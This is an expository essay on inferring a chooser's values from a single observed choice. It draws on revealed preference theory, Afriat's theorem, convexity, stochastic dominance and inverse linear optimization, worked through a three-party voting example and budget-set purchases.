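# What a single observed choice reveals about the chooser's values

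## What is observed and what is to be inferred

People's choices are evidence of what they value. Economists, psychologists, operations researchers and computer scientists have all built methods for inferring values from choices, usually from many choices by the same person. The smallest case is a single choice, where the observer knows only which options the person had and which one they took.

*Revealing Features from Optimal Choice* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2023) gives an example simple enough to work out by hand. Three parties stand for election, each with one pledge on the defence budget and one on international aid. Party A offers (5,0), meaning that defence spending goes up by 5 and aid stays where it is. Party B offers (4,4) and party C offers (0,5). A voter picks B. The task is to infer from this vote what the voter cares about.

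Several explanations fit the vote for B. The voter may want as much new spending as possible, since B's pledges add up to 8 and each rival's to 5, or may want the two budgets to rise in step. Someone who cares three times as much about defence as about aid would also choose B, and so would someone with the opposite priorities. But a voter who cared only about increasing defence spending would have chosen A. The vote therefore rules out some values and leaves many others possible, and the task is to determine exactly which.

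### Where the question comes from

In economics, the question goes back to Paul Samuelson, who took it up in 1938 as a doctoral student at Harvard. Earlier economists had explained choices by utility, meaning an amount of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto had objected that nobody could accurately measure such amounts and that economists should consider only how options rank. Samuelson thought even the newest theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", so he started from purchases instead. A consumer who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals something about how the two compare. Econlib's short biography *Paul Anthony Samuelson* describes his practical aim as telling from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off.

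Scholars disagree about whether Samuelson meant to do without preferences as states of mind. Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, reads his project that way. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, goes through the Harvard papers and rejects this reading, arguing that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson favoured a theory of choice built on rankings. If a preference is only a pattern of choices, there is little behind the voter's choice for an observer to discover. Hausman himself argues that economists in practice treat preferences as states of mind that, together with beliefs, produce choices. On that view, the observer can look for the state of mind behind the vote.

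The ballot lists parties, but the voter in the example compares budgets. That step comes from the economist Kelvin Lancaster, whose *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966, reprinted 1976) proposed that people have preferences over the characteristics of goods, and that each good delivers its characteristics in fixed proportions. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why one might want this. Whether somebody prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A party platform is a bundle in Lancaster's sense, because nobody can vote for A's defence budget together with C's aid budget. *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model* (Wierenga, 1984) connected the idea to the multi-attribute models that consumer researchers had developed from behavioural science. Economists still build on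 Lancaster's idea, as in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf, 2026). Lancaster assumed that the characteristics are known and the same for everybody. Kops and colleagues drop the assumption that they are the same for everybody, and try to infer which characteristics matter to a particular chooser.

Operations researchers normally compute the best plan for a given objective, such as the lowest cost, but in inverse optimization they start with the plan and infer the objective. *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020) gives the example of the inverse minimum spanning tree, where the observer sees which links someone used to connect a network and infers what the links must have cost. Related methods include inverse reinforcement learning, used in designing AI systems that learn what people want, and Bayesian inverse planning, used in psychology. *Learning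 the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes both as inverting a model of rational choice, and warns that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

### Rankings, weights and features

An *observation* consists of the set of options the chooser could have taken, called the *feasible set* or menu, and the option taken. For the voter, the feasible set is {A, B, C} and the option taken is B. A *feature* is a measurable characteristic of an option. The example has two features, the increase in defence spending and the increase in aid.

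A *weight vector* assigns one number, or weight, to each feature. The weight's size measures how much the feature counts, and its sign shows whether the chooser wants more or less of it, so a voter who wants less defence has a negative weight on defence. Given weights w₁ for defence and w₂ for aid, a platform (x₁, x₂) scores w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A *linear chooser* takes the option with the highest score. With weights (1,1), for instance, A scores 5, B scores 8 and C scores 5, so this chooser votes for B. A chooser's *type* is the set of features that matter to them, which for a linear chooser are the features with nonzero weights.

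The observer might want to infer the voter's ranking of the parties, the weights that produce that ranking, or the list of features that matter to the voter. These are easy to confuse, and a few made-up voters help to distinguish them.

| Weights (defence, aid) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking | Features that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 0 | A, B, C | defence |
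| (10, 1) | 50 | 44 | 5 | A, B, C | defence and aid |
| (2, 1) | 10 | 12 | 5 | B, A, C | defence and aid |
| (3, 2) | 15 | 20 | 10 | B, A, C | defence and aid |
| (2, 3) | 10 | 20 | 15 | B, C, A | defence and aid |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 5 | C, B, A | aid |

Someone who knows the weights can work out everything else in the row, but the rest of the row doesn't determine the weights. The voters with weights (1,0) and (10,1) rank the parties identically, though the first ignores aid. The voters with (2,1) and (3,2) agree on the ranking and on which features matter, but differ in how much aid would make up for a cut in defence. So an observer who learned a voter's full ranking might still be unsure about the type, and would be unsure about the weights.

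The type leaves out direction as well as size, so a voter who wants defence spending cut and ignores aid has the same type as one who wants it raised and ignores aid. With two features there are three types (defence only, aid only, both). With N features there are 2^N − 1, which is more than a million for twenty features. Kops and colleagues think the long list is a reason to treat the type as an open question, because it is psychologically unrealistic to suppose anyone considers every conceivable feature.

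A weighted sum is a strong assumption, and a large part of its appeal is that a linear chooser is the easiest to calculate with. It implies that an extra unit of aid is worth the same to the voter whatever the size of the defence budget. The voter who wants the two budgets to rise in step does not fit this assumption, because this voter welcomes more aid only until it overtakes defence. Such a voter also picks B, but no weight vector describes the reason. Much can be learned about features without assuming linearity.

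### Why the rejected options carry the information

All of this needs some link between what the voter values and what the voter does. The working assumption for the next several sections is that the chooser knows the menu and takes what is best by their own lights. In the example, the voter knows that A, B and C are standing, knows what each has pledged, and votes for a party that no other party beats in the voter's own ranking. Hausman points out that beliefs need no separate mention under these conditions, because what the chooser believes matches the facts. "Best" allows for ties, and it carries no suggestion that the voter is selfish or wise. (Real voters misread manifestos and vote tactically, which is reason enough to come back to the assumption later.)

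Under that assumption, the vote for B implies that B is at least as good as A and at least as good as C. Each comparison is with a party the voter rejected, so the rejected parties limit what the observer can learn.

If B had stood alone, every voter in the table would have chosen it, and the vote would have shown nothing about the voter's values. If A also stands, the voters with weights (1,0) and (10,1) switch to A. The voter who cares only about aid still picks B, which offers 4 in aid while A offers none, and leaves B only when C enters and offers 5. A vote for B looks the same in all three elections, but it rules out none of the six voters in the first, two in the second and three in the third.

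But a longer menu does not always make a vote more informative. Suppose a fourth party, D, has the platform (1,1). Going from A to B changes the budgets by (−1,+4), and going from C to B changes them by (+4,−1). These changes add up to (+3,+3), which is the change from D to B. If a linear chooser considers neither of the first two changes a loss, they cannot consider the sum a loss. So a linear chooser who ranks B at least as high as A and C must also rank it at least as high as D, and choosing B over D reveals nothing more about their values.

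### What the numbers mean

The scores in the table show only the order in which each voter ranks the parties, not how much the voter likes each one. Economists now use the word *utility* for a number that marks an option's place in someone's ranking, and Hausman stresses that it is neither pleasure nor anything else that people seek or accumulate. He pictures a person writing the options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines, and then numbering the lines. Utility of this sort is called *ordinal* because any numbers will do as long as higher lines get higher numbers. For a voter who ranks B first, A second and C third, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 are correct, and so are 100, 2 and −7.

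*Cardinal* utility also gives meaning to the size of the gaps between options. Economists derive it from choices between gambles. An economist might offer the same voter either A for certain or a lottery that brings B to power with probability p and C otherwise. If the voter is indifferent when p is 0.9, then A's utility is nine tenths of the way from C's to B's. By the standard theory of choice under risk, a set of such answers determines the utilities except for the zero point and unit, which are a matter of convention, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The vote for B involved no lottery, so an observer cannot tell from it how far B is ahead of the others in this sense.

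Choices can reveal a linear chooser's weights at best up to a positive scale factor. Multiplying the weights (3,2) by ten changes the scores from 15, 20 and 10 to 150, 200 and 100, but it does not change which option wins, on this menu or any other. No choice could therefore distinguish a chooser with weights (3,2) from one with weights (30,20). The factor has to be positive because a negative one reverses the ranking. Analysts usually fix the scale by convention, for instance by making the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. They also exclude the vector (0,0), under which all options tie and any vote would count as a best choice.

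This leaves the signs of the weights and the ratios between them. A ratio is a rate of exchange: a voter with a weight of 3 on defence and 2 on aid would give up 2 units of defence for 3 units of aid and be no worse off. The ratio depends on the units, so switching aid from billions to millions while keeping defence in billions makes the weight on aid a thousand times smaller, although the voter has not changed. The claim "Defence matters more to this voter than aid" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the units, such as "per billion".

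### Excluded, possible and probable

Given the working assumption, the vote for B rules out a voter who cares only about raising defence spending, because such a person votes for A. The voter may have the weights (3,2), but the vote does little to show this, since (2,1) and (2,3) explain it equally well. If all the remaining candidates have something in common, the observer can still assert that common part. Here, every linear chooser who votes for B cares about both budgets, so the observer can conclude that this voter does too.

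People who need a single answer often pick one set of values that fits the observed choice and work with it. That may do no harm if the goal is to act well on the voter's behalf. *Inverse Active Sensing* points out that one recovered set of values is of limited use for understanding what drives someone's behaviour.

Judging one remaining type of voter more probable than another requires information from outside the vote. Suppose an earlier survey had found nine voters with weights (3,2) for every one with weights (2,3). Both types are certain to vote for B, so seeing the vote leaves the odds between them at nine to one. An observer who started from even odds would likewise stay at even odds. Both observers can rule out the defence-only voter, but they still disagree about the rest because they started with different beliefs. Aggregate data might give them a reason to change their odds. *Identifying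 Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) examines when the shares of a whole population choosing each option reveal how common each type is.

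## What one choice reveals when no form of preference is assumed

Suppose the observer drops the weights and assumes only that the voter ranks the parties, possibly with ties, and votes for one at the top. A voter who thinks all three parties equally good could then have voted for any of them. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) point out in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that indifference can explain every choice from every menu in this way. To *rationalize* observed choices is to explain them as the best available under some preference or utility function. A constant utility function, which gives all options the same number, rationalizes anything a person could do, so without further assumptions no choice can refute the hypothesis that people choose what they most prefer.

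To learn more, the observer has to assume a property that rules out total indifference. Economists often use a very weak one, *local non-satiation*, which means that within any distance of any bundle of goods, however small, there is another bundle the chooser likes better. This doesn't specify what the chooser wants, and it doesn't help someone studying the vote, because the only options are three widely separated platforms and the nearby improvement need not be among them.

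A stronger assumption is that *more is better*, meaning that a bundle with more of one good and no less of any other is better. This is fairly safe for groceries, since people can give away what they don't want, but much less safe for government budgets, since some voters want defence spending cut. Nishimura and colleagues describe assumptions of this kind as a dominance relation, an ordering that the observer assumes every chooser agrees on rather than inferring it from the choice.

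### What a purchase reveals

Economists worked out the consequences for shoppers. A shopper who buys a bundle x = (x₁, x₂) of two goods at prices p = (p₁, p₂) pays p·x = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂. The bundles the shopper can afford form a *linear budget set*, which corresponds to the voter's options {A, B, C}.

If a shopper buys x at prices p when another bundle y costs no more, so that p·x ≥ p·y, economists call x *revealed preferred* to y. If y costs strictly less, they call x *strictly revealed preferred* to y. Assuming the shopper takes one of the best affordable bundles, x is at least as good as y in the first case. In the second case, the shopper could have bought y and spent the change on a little more of everything. That larger bundle is better than y, and x is at least as good as the larger bundle, so x is better than y.

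The step fails when the change won't buy anything. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give an example with goods sold only in whole units. The first good costs 3 per unit and the second costs 2, and a shopper with 3 to spend buys one unit of the first. The shopper may well like the two goods equally, because the 1 saved by buying the second would have bought nothing. With the prices swapped, the same shopper might pay 3 for the second good. The two purchases look contradictory, but someone who cares only about the number of units could make both. Polisson and Quah (2013) showed that the difficulty disappears if the shopper can spend the change on at least one divisible good, even one the observer never sees. The rest of this section assumes divisible goods unless otherwise stated.

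Suppose a shopper with 10 to spend faces prices (1,1) and buys (6,4). Here is how some other bundles compare with (6,4), given that more is better.

| Bundle | Cost at prices (1,1) | Compared with (6,4) |
|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 6 | worse |
| (5,5) | 10 | no better |
| (9,1) | 10 | no better |
| (7,4) | 11 | better |
| (5,6) | 11 | open |
| (100,3) | 103 | open |

The first three rows follow from the purchase. Every bundle that costs less than 10 is worse than (6,4), and every other bundle that costs exactly 10 is no better. The fourth row does not depend on the purchase, since (7,4) is better because it contains more of one good and as much of the other. We still don't know how (6,4) compares with bundles that cost more than 10 but contain less than 6 of the first good or less than 4 of the second.

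Some people would rather have (6,4) than (100,3), such as a baker who needs flour and butter in the ratio 6 to 4 and has almost no use for a surplus of either.

### Purchases that contradict each other

A second purchase can conflict with the first, so that no ranking is consistent with both. Suppose prices change to (2,1) and the shopper now has 16 and buys (7,2). At the old prices (7,2) cost only 9, so the first purchase reveals that (6,4) is better than (7,2). At the new prices (6,4) also costs 16, so the second purchase reveals that (7,2) is at least as good as (6,4).

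The *weak axiom of revealed preference*, or WARP, excludes this pattern. A set of purchases satisfies WARP if it contains no two bundles x and y such that x is revealed preferred to y while y is strictly revealed preferred to x. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, excludes longer cycles as well. Write R for "revealed preferred to" and P for "strictly revealed preferred to". GARP then holds if no sequence of purchased bundles satisfies

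x¹ R x² R … R xᴷ and xᴷ P x¹.

If such a sequence existed, the chain of R's would imply that x¹ is at least as good as xᴷ, and the P at the end would imply that x¹ is worse than xᴷ.

The weak axiom goes back to Samuelson's work of 1938. Hendrik Houthakker extended the idea to longer cycles in 1950, and Hal Varian gave the generalized axiom its name in 1982. With only two goods, WARP and GARP are equivalent, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, so an observer need only compare purchases in pairs. With three or more goods, a shopper can avoid every conflict between two bundles and still go round in a circle of three. (Whether choosers owe anybody this sort of consistency is another matter, and one on which the economist Amartya Sen had doubts.)

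GARP also allows a prediction from a single purchase. Suppose the observer has seen only the purchase of (6,4) and knows that the shopper will next face prices (2,1) and spend exactly 16. At those prices (6,4) also costs 16, so whatever the shopper buys will be revealed preferred to it. A bundle on the new budget line with x₁ of the first good has 16 − 2x₁ of the second, so it would have cost 16 − x₁ at the old prices. If x₁ is more than 6, this is less than the 10 the shopper spent on (6,4), so (6,4) is strictly revealed preferred to that bundle. The shopper therefore cannot buy more than 6 of the first good without violating GARP, although 16 would pay for 8. This rules out a quarter of the new budget line without assuming any form for the utility function.

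It has not ruled out anything else on that line. Here are three shoppers who could all have bought (6,4) at the original prices.

| Shopper | Purchase at prices (2,1) with 16 to spend |
|---|---|
| treats a unit of either good as equally valuable | (0, 16) |
| always spends three fifths of the money on the first good | (4.8, 6.4) |
| wants the goods in the ratio 6 to 4 | (6, 4) |

The prediction also depends on where the second budget line lies. At prices (2,1), it rules out some purchases only if the shopper spends between 16 and 20. A shopper who spends less than 16 cannot afford the old bundle, so the new purchase reveals nothing about it. If the shopper spends more than 20, every bundle on the new line would have cost more than 10 at the old prices, so the old purchase reveals nothing about any of them.

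An observer can also ask at which prices a consumer could buy a given bundle without contradicting the purchases already on record, a question that Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, attribute to Varian. If the second good is priced at 1 and the first at q, (7,2) costs 7q + 2 and (6,4) costs 6q + 4. Buying (7,2) contradicts the earlier purchase if (6,4) costs no more, which happens when q is 2 or higher. So this shopper could still buy (7,2) without contradiction, but only when the first good costs less than twice as much as the second.

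### Afriat's theorem and the single purchase

Anyone who maximizes a utility function in which more is better will satisfy GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse holds too, so the absence of cycles is all that an observer needs to check. Let pᵗ be the prices at purchase t and xᵗ the bundle bought. For any finite set of purchases from linear budget sets, *Afriat's theorem* states that these four conditions are equivalent:

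1. Some locally non-satiated preference rationalizes the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one of each for every purchase, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for all s and t.
4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the purchases.

A concave function gives the average of two bundles at least the average of their utilities.

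The inequalities in the third condition have a natural reading. The number uᵗ is the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λᵗ is what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper at that moment, measured in utility. The term pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is the extra money that bundle s would have cost at t. So bundle s can exceed bundle t in utility by no more than the value of that extra money, and if s would have cost less, its utility must be lower. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, either finds suitable numbers or shows that none exist. If they exist, the function

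U(x) = the smallest, over all t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ)

is a utility function that rationalizes every purchase.

For the contradictory purchases (6,4) and (7,2), the inequalities are u² ≤ u¹ − λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u². Since λ¹ is positive, no numbers satisfy both. If the shopper had instead bought (5,6), which also costs 16, the second time, the inequalities would have been u² ≤ u¹ + λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u². Setting u¹ to 0 and the other three numbers to 1 satisfies them. The resulting utility of a bundle is the smaller of x₁ + x₂ − 10 and 2x₁ + x₂ − 15. It gives (6,4) a utility of 0, the highest the shopper could reach on the first occasion, and (5,6) a utility of 1, the highest on the second.

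With a single purchase, the only inequality compares the purchase with itself. It reads u¹ ≤ u¹ + λ¹·0, which is true whatever the numbers. GARP holds for the same reason, since a violation would require x¹ to cost less than x¹. No single purchase from a linear budget set can violate GARP, and with u¹ = 0 and λ¹ = 1 Afriat's formula gives a utility function that rationalizes it:

U(x) = p·(x − x¹).

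For the shopper who bought (6,4), this is x₁ + x₂ − 10. It describes someone who values a bundle at exactly what it costs, so all the bundles on the budget line, including (6,4), are equally good.

The result does not depend on total indifference, or on any ties between bundles. The shopper who always spends three fifths of the money on the first good also buys (6,4), and prefers it to every other affordable bundle. Dziewulski and colleagues give stricter versions of the theorem, which require the utility function to have a single best bundle in every budget set or to be smooth. A single purchase automatically satisfies the conditions of those versions too.

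Because the first and fourth conditions are equivalent, any finite record of purchases from linear budget sets that fits a locally non-satiated preference also fits one with a concave utility function. Such a record, however long, can therefore neither contradict the assumption of concavity nor provide evidence for it.

### How one choice can refute "more is better"

A single recorded purchase cannot refute "more is better", partly because of how economists record it. Afriat's data consist of prices and bundles, and the analyst takes the shopper's income to be whatever the bundle cost. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, remarks that this presumes consumers spend everything they have, which is sometimes questionable. Suppose the observer knows from a bank statement that the shopper had 10 to spend, and sees the shopper buy (5,4) at prices (1,1). The shopper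 could have afforded (6,4), which contains more of the first good and as much of the second, so this one purchase refutes "more is better".

In *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) make the hidden assumption explicit by requiring that no option in the menu dominate the chosen one. They note that Afriat's set-up builds in this condition by equating income with spending. If the shopper saved some money for later, those savings are themselves a good, and the observer described the menu badly by leaving them out.

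Feasible sets also need not come from fixed prices. Shops give quantity discounts, governments ration goods, and the amounts of beans and tomatoes a gardener can grow depend on the soil. Forges and Minelli (2009), in *Afriat's theorem for general budget sets*, extended Afriat's result to such cases by describing each feasible set with an increasing function g that is zero or negative for feasible bundles. In Afriat's inequalities, gᵗ(xˢ) replaces pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ), and GARP is again necessary and sufficient for a rationalizing utility function that is continuous and locally non-satiated. The proof assumes that g is exactly zero at the chosen bundle, which places the choice on the outer boundary of the feasible set (see their working paper, *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, 2006).

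Suppose the gardener can grow any combination with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 50. Choosing (5,5) uses the garden's full capacity, which is consistent with "more is better". If the gardener chooses (4,4) instead, that single choice refutes the assumption, because (5,5) was feasible and has more of both.

The same test applies to the voter. If the fourth party, D, runs on its platform of (1,1), a vote for D refutes the idea that the voter wants more of both kinds of spending, because B offers more of each. A vote for A, B or C is consistent with that idea. A choice is *admissible* if no feasible alternative is better on some relevant feature and at least as good on the rest. When both budgets are relevant, A, B and C are all admissible.

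Any single admissible choice, from any menu, fits some ranking in which more is better. One such ranking scores each option by its worst shortfall from the chosen one. If a voter chooses B, platform A scores −4 because it offers 1 more than B on defence but 4 less on aid. C also scores −4, and B scores 0. An option could score above 0 only by offering more of everything than the chosen one, which admissibility rules out. Breaking ties by total spending ensures that a platform with more of one thing and no less of the other always ranks higher. A single choice can therefore refute "more is better" only by being inadmissible.

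### What convexity adds

Economists commonly also assume that preferences are *convex*, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, then any mixture of the two is at least as good as y. In effect, the chooser has no taste for extremes. The baker and the shopper who counts units both have convex preferences. Quah and Tang study when observed choices fit a convex preference.

For linear budget sets, convexity adds no further test, as the fourth condition of Afriat's theorem implies. For a single choice it adds none on any menu, because the ranking by worst shortfall is convex. If the feasible sets are not linear, two choices are enough to refute convexity. Suppose someone chooses (8,1) when the only alternative is (5,5), and on another occasion chooses (1,8) when the only alternative is (5,5). The midpoint of the two chosen options is (4.5, 4.5), which is worse than (5,5) if more is better,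 and therefore worse than both (8,1) and (1,8). Convexity requires the midpoint to be at least as good as one of them. Each choice alone is compatible with convexity, and a person who prefers lopsided bundles could make both.

One choice cannot refute convexity, but assuming convexity can let us infer more from that choice. The shopper who bought (6,4) at prices (1,1) rejected (7,3) and (9,1), which also cost 10. Without convexity, we can't tell from the purchase how those two bundles compare. But (7,3) is a mixture of two parts (6,4) and one part (9,1). Since (6,4) is at least as good as (9,1), convexity implies that (7,3) is at least as good as (9,1). In general, moving along the budget line away from the purchased bundle never makes this shopper better off.

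No party offered the platform (4.5, 2), which lies halfway between A and B, but we can still compare it with A if the voter's preferences are convex. The vote for B shows that the voter finds B at least as good as A, so by convexity the voter must also find (4.5, 2) at least as good as A. We don't need to assume that the voter wants more spending.

The comparisons left open in the first table stay open even if preferences are convex. The shopper who counts units prefers (5,6) and (100,3) to (6,4), the baker prefers (6,4) to both, and both people have convex preferences. Quah and Tang give a general procedure for finding which comparisons are settled. To test whether x must be at least as good as y, the observer adds the claim that y is strictly better than x to what the choices revealed, and checks whether any convex preference still fits. If none does, x is at least as good as y under every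 convex preference compatible with the data.

### Stronger assumptions about risk

A purchase under risk can pass GARP and still look like a mistake. Dziewulski and colleagues consider bundles that list the money a person receives in each of two equally likely states of the world. At prices (2,1), someone buys (1,0), which costs 2 and pays 1 if the first state occurs. For the same cost, the buyer could have had (0,2), which pays 2 if the second state occurs and so offers the same chance of a prize twice as large.

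(0,2) *first-order stochastically dominates* (1,0), meaning that for every amount of money, it gives at least as high a chance of receiving more than that amount, and for some amounts a higher one. GARP allows the purchase of (1,0) because it is a single purchase from a linear budget set. The utility function 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 rationalizes it, but only by valuing money in the first state twice as much as money in the second. A buyer who cares only about amounts and their probabilities would not value the states differently, so this one purchase refutes the theory that the buyer cares only about those things.

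Nishimura, Ok and Quah give the general version in the published form of their comprehensive approach (2017). They let the observer replace "more is better" with whatever dominance relation suits the problem. Choosing x over z then also reveals that x is better than anything z strictly dominates. The buyer chose (1,0) over (0,2), and (0,2) strictly dominates (1,0), so (1,0) is revealed to be better than itself, which is a cycle of length one. Polisson, Quah and Renou used the result in 2020 to test whether people maximize a utility function that respects stochastic dominance.

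Common measures of rationality miss this kind of choice. The most widely used, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, measures how far an analyst would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove the cycles. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, criticize it for ignoring stochastically dominated choices. The purchase of (1,0) creates no cycle in the ordinary sense, so it gets a perfect score.

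Economists often also assume that people are risk-averse maximizers of *expected utility*. Such a person assigns a utility to each amount of money, with each extra unit adding no more utility than the one before, and ranks bundles by their probability-weighted average utility. Under this assumption, a single purchase can rule out even more. Suppose the first state has probability 2/3 and the second 1/3, the prices are (3,1), and someone spends 11 on (3,2).

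No affordable bundle stochastically dominates this purchase. A dominating bundle would have to pay at least 3 with probability 2/3, which requires at least 3 in the first state, and it would also have to pay at least 2 in the second. Those minimum payments already cost 11. But the buyer could have spent the 11 on (2.75, 2.75), which pays 2.75 for certain, while (3,2) is risky and pays only about 2.67 on average. A risk-averse expected-utility maximizer would have preferred the certain amount. Echenique's survey gives the general rule that such a person takes more money in one state than in another only if money in that state costs no more per unit of probability. The first state costs 4.5 per unit of probability and the second costs 3, yet the buyer took more money in the first.

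These cases differ in how many rankings the observer considers. Each added assumption rules out some rankings. The fewer that remain, the more comparisons they all agree on, so a choice that fits one of them is more informative. But it also becomes more likely that none of them fits the choice.

| Assumption | A single choice that would refute it |
|---|---|
| the chooser has some ranking, possibly all ties | none |
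| more is better | (5,4) at prices (1,1) with 10 to spend |
| more is better, and preferences are convex | the same |
| only amounts and probabilities matter, and better chances of more money are better | (1,0) at prices (2,1), states equally likely |
| risk-averse expected utility | (3,2) at prices (3,1), probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 |

A single admissible choice can also refute the weighted sum. In every such case, the choice shows that either the assumption or the observer's account of the situation is wrong. The person who bought (1,0) at double the price may own a house that floods in the first state, and so need the money more then. The purchase would then be sensible insurance, and stochastic dominance would be the wrong standard for that buyer.

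Quah and Tang's results give some idea of how much the choice of assumption matters. They analysed 103 people, each of whom had made 37 choices between pairs of lotteries in an experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. The choices of 100 people fitted a ranking that respects first-order stochastic dominance. Only 20 people's choices fitted a ranking that respects *second-order* stochastic dominance, which adds risk aversion by ranking the less spread-out of two lotteries with the same average as better. Also requiring the ranking to be convex left the 100 unchanged and reduced the 20 to 19. When Quah and Tang allowed one choice per person to be discarded, 46 people fitted a ranking with second-order dominance, but only 34 fitted one that was also convex.

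## The feature weights that would explain a choice

Assuming a weighted sum narrows the possibilities much further than assuming only that more is better. If the voter is a linear chooser with weights w₁ for defence and w₂ for aid, A scores 5w₁, B scores 4w₁ + 4w₂ and C scores 5w₂. A vote for B means that neither rival scores higher, and each comparison gives one inequality:

- B against A: 4w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 5w₁, so w₁ ≤ 4w₂
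- B against C: 4w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 5w₂, so w₂ ≤ 4w₁

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives w₁ ≤ 16w₁, so w₁ can't be negative. By the same argument, neither can w₂. If either weight were zero, the inequalities would force the other to be zero too. Both weights are therefore positive, even though nobody assumed that the voter wants more spending.

If we scale the weights to add up to 1, w₁ must lie between 0.2 and 0.8 to satisfy the inequalities. The weights (3,2) then give a w₁ of 0.6, which is inside this range, and (10,1) give about 0.91, which is outside it.

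The same method works for any menu. If someone chooses x* and rejects x, their weights must satisfy w·(x* − x) ≥ 0. The *normal cone* of x* is the set of all weight vectors that satisfy this inequality for every rejected x. It is called a cone because it contains every positive multiple of each of its members. If two weight vectors both explain a choice, any weighted average of them does too, because the same weighted average of their inequalities also holds. For example, if w₁ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.7 both explain a vote for B, so does w₁ = 0.5.

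### How much each vote reveals

We can draw a weight vector as an arrow from the origin, and only the arrow's direction affects the vote. The arrows that explain a vote for B lie between (4,1) and (1,4), an angle of about 62 degrees, or 17% of all directions. The arrows that explain a vote for A span about 149 degrees, as do those for C.

| Vote | Condition on the weights | Share of all directions | Share if neither weight is negative |
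|---|---|---|---|
| A | w₁ ≥ 4w₂ and w₁ ≥ w₂ | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| B | w₁ ≤ 4w₂ and w₂ ≤ 4w₁ | 17.2% | 68.8% |
| C | w₂ ≥ 4w₁ and w₂ ≥ w₁ | 41.4% | 15.6% |

The range for A is so wide because voters with very different aims would choose it. Some want more defence spending and less aid. Others want both budgets cut but care more about cutting aid. With weights (−1,−2), for example, A scores −5, C −10 and B −12. An observer with no prior knowledge of the weights' signs therefore can't tell from a vote for A whether the voter wants more or less of either kind of spending.

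Now suppose the observer knows that the voter regards neither kind of spending as bad. This adds nothing to a vote for B, which already implies that both weights are positive. But it removes more than nine tenths of the directions that could explain a vote for A, leaving only 14 degrees, so a vote for A is now more informative than a vote for B. If the voter chooses A, the scaled w₁ must be at least 0.8, which means a unit of defence counts at least four times as much as a unit of aid.

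The percentages, like the weights, depend on the units. If we measure aid in units a tenth the size, B's share of all directions falls from 17% to under 6%. The shares therefore measure how tightly a vote limits the weights once we have chosen the units, not the probability that a voter will choose each party.

### Corners, edges and interior points

Often the options are too many to list, and the observer knows only the constraints they satisfy. Suppose a finance minister can choose any pair of increases (x₁, x₂) that satisfies

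x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 20 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 20.

This feasible set is a four-sided figure with corners at (0,0), A, B and C. It contains infinitely many options, so we can't check the inequalities one by one. Only the constraints that are *active* at the chosen point matter, meaning those that hold with equality there. At B, these are the last two, with coefficients (4,1) and (1,4). The weight vectors that explain the choice of B are exactly the sums of non-negative multiples of these two vectors. The weights (3,2), for example, are two thirds of (4,1) plus one third of (1,4). The weights (10,1) would require a negative multiple of (1,4), so a minister with those weights would not choose B.

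A physical picture helps to explain why this works. Imagine a force pushing a ball in the direction of the weights until the ball comes to rest against some walls. Walls can push but not pull, and only the walls that touch the ball push at all. The ball stays where it is only if the pushes of those walls can cancel the force. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, used this property to describe all the cost vectors that make a given solution optimal, and Gupta and Zhang (2020), in *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, prove a version for several observations. (Both papers minimize costs, which reverses some signs.)

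How much the choice reveals depends on where the chosen point lies.

| Point chosen | Active constraints | Weights that explain it |
|---|---|---|
| (4,4), a corner | 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 20 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 20 | scaled w₁ from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| (4.5,2), on an edge | 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 20 | scaled w₁ exactly 0.8 |
| (3,3), in the interior | none | none |

The edge point determines the weights completely, but a minister with weights (4,1) is indifferent between all the points on the edge from A to B, and must have picked (4.5,2) for some other reason or for none. The inference is also fragile. If the minister's office had reported (4.4,2) by mistake, the reported point would have been in the interior, and only the weights (0,0) would have explained it.

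Choosing corner A also reveals more here than it did on the ballot. The minister could have left both budgets alone, which would have scored 0, so choosing A implies that 5w₁ is at least 0. A minister who chose A therefore did not want defence spending cut, but a voter who chose A might have, because every party on the ballot proposed some increase.

### When the options do not vary enough

Suppose all three parties also promise to raise health spending by 2. The platforms are then (5,0,2), (4,4,2) and (0,5,2), with a third weight, w₃, for health. The health promise adds 2w₃ to every score, so w₃ cancels out of both inequalities. The vote for B still limits w₁ and w₂ as before, but w₃ could be any number, positive or negative.

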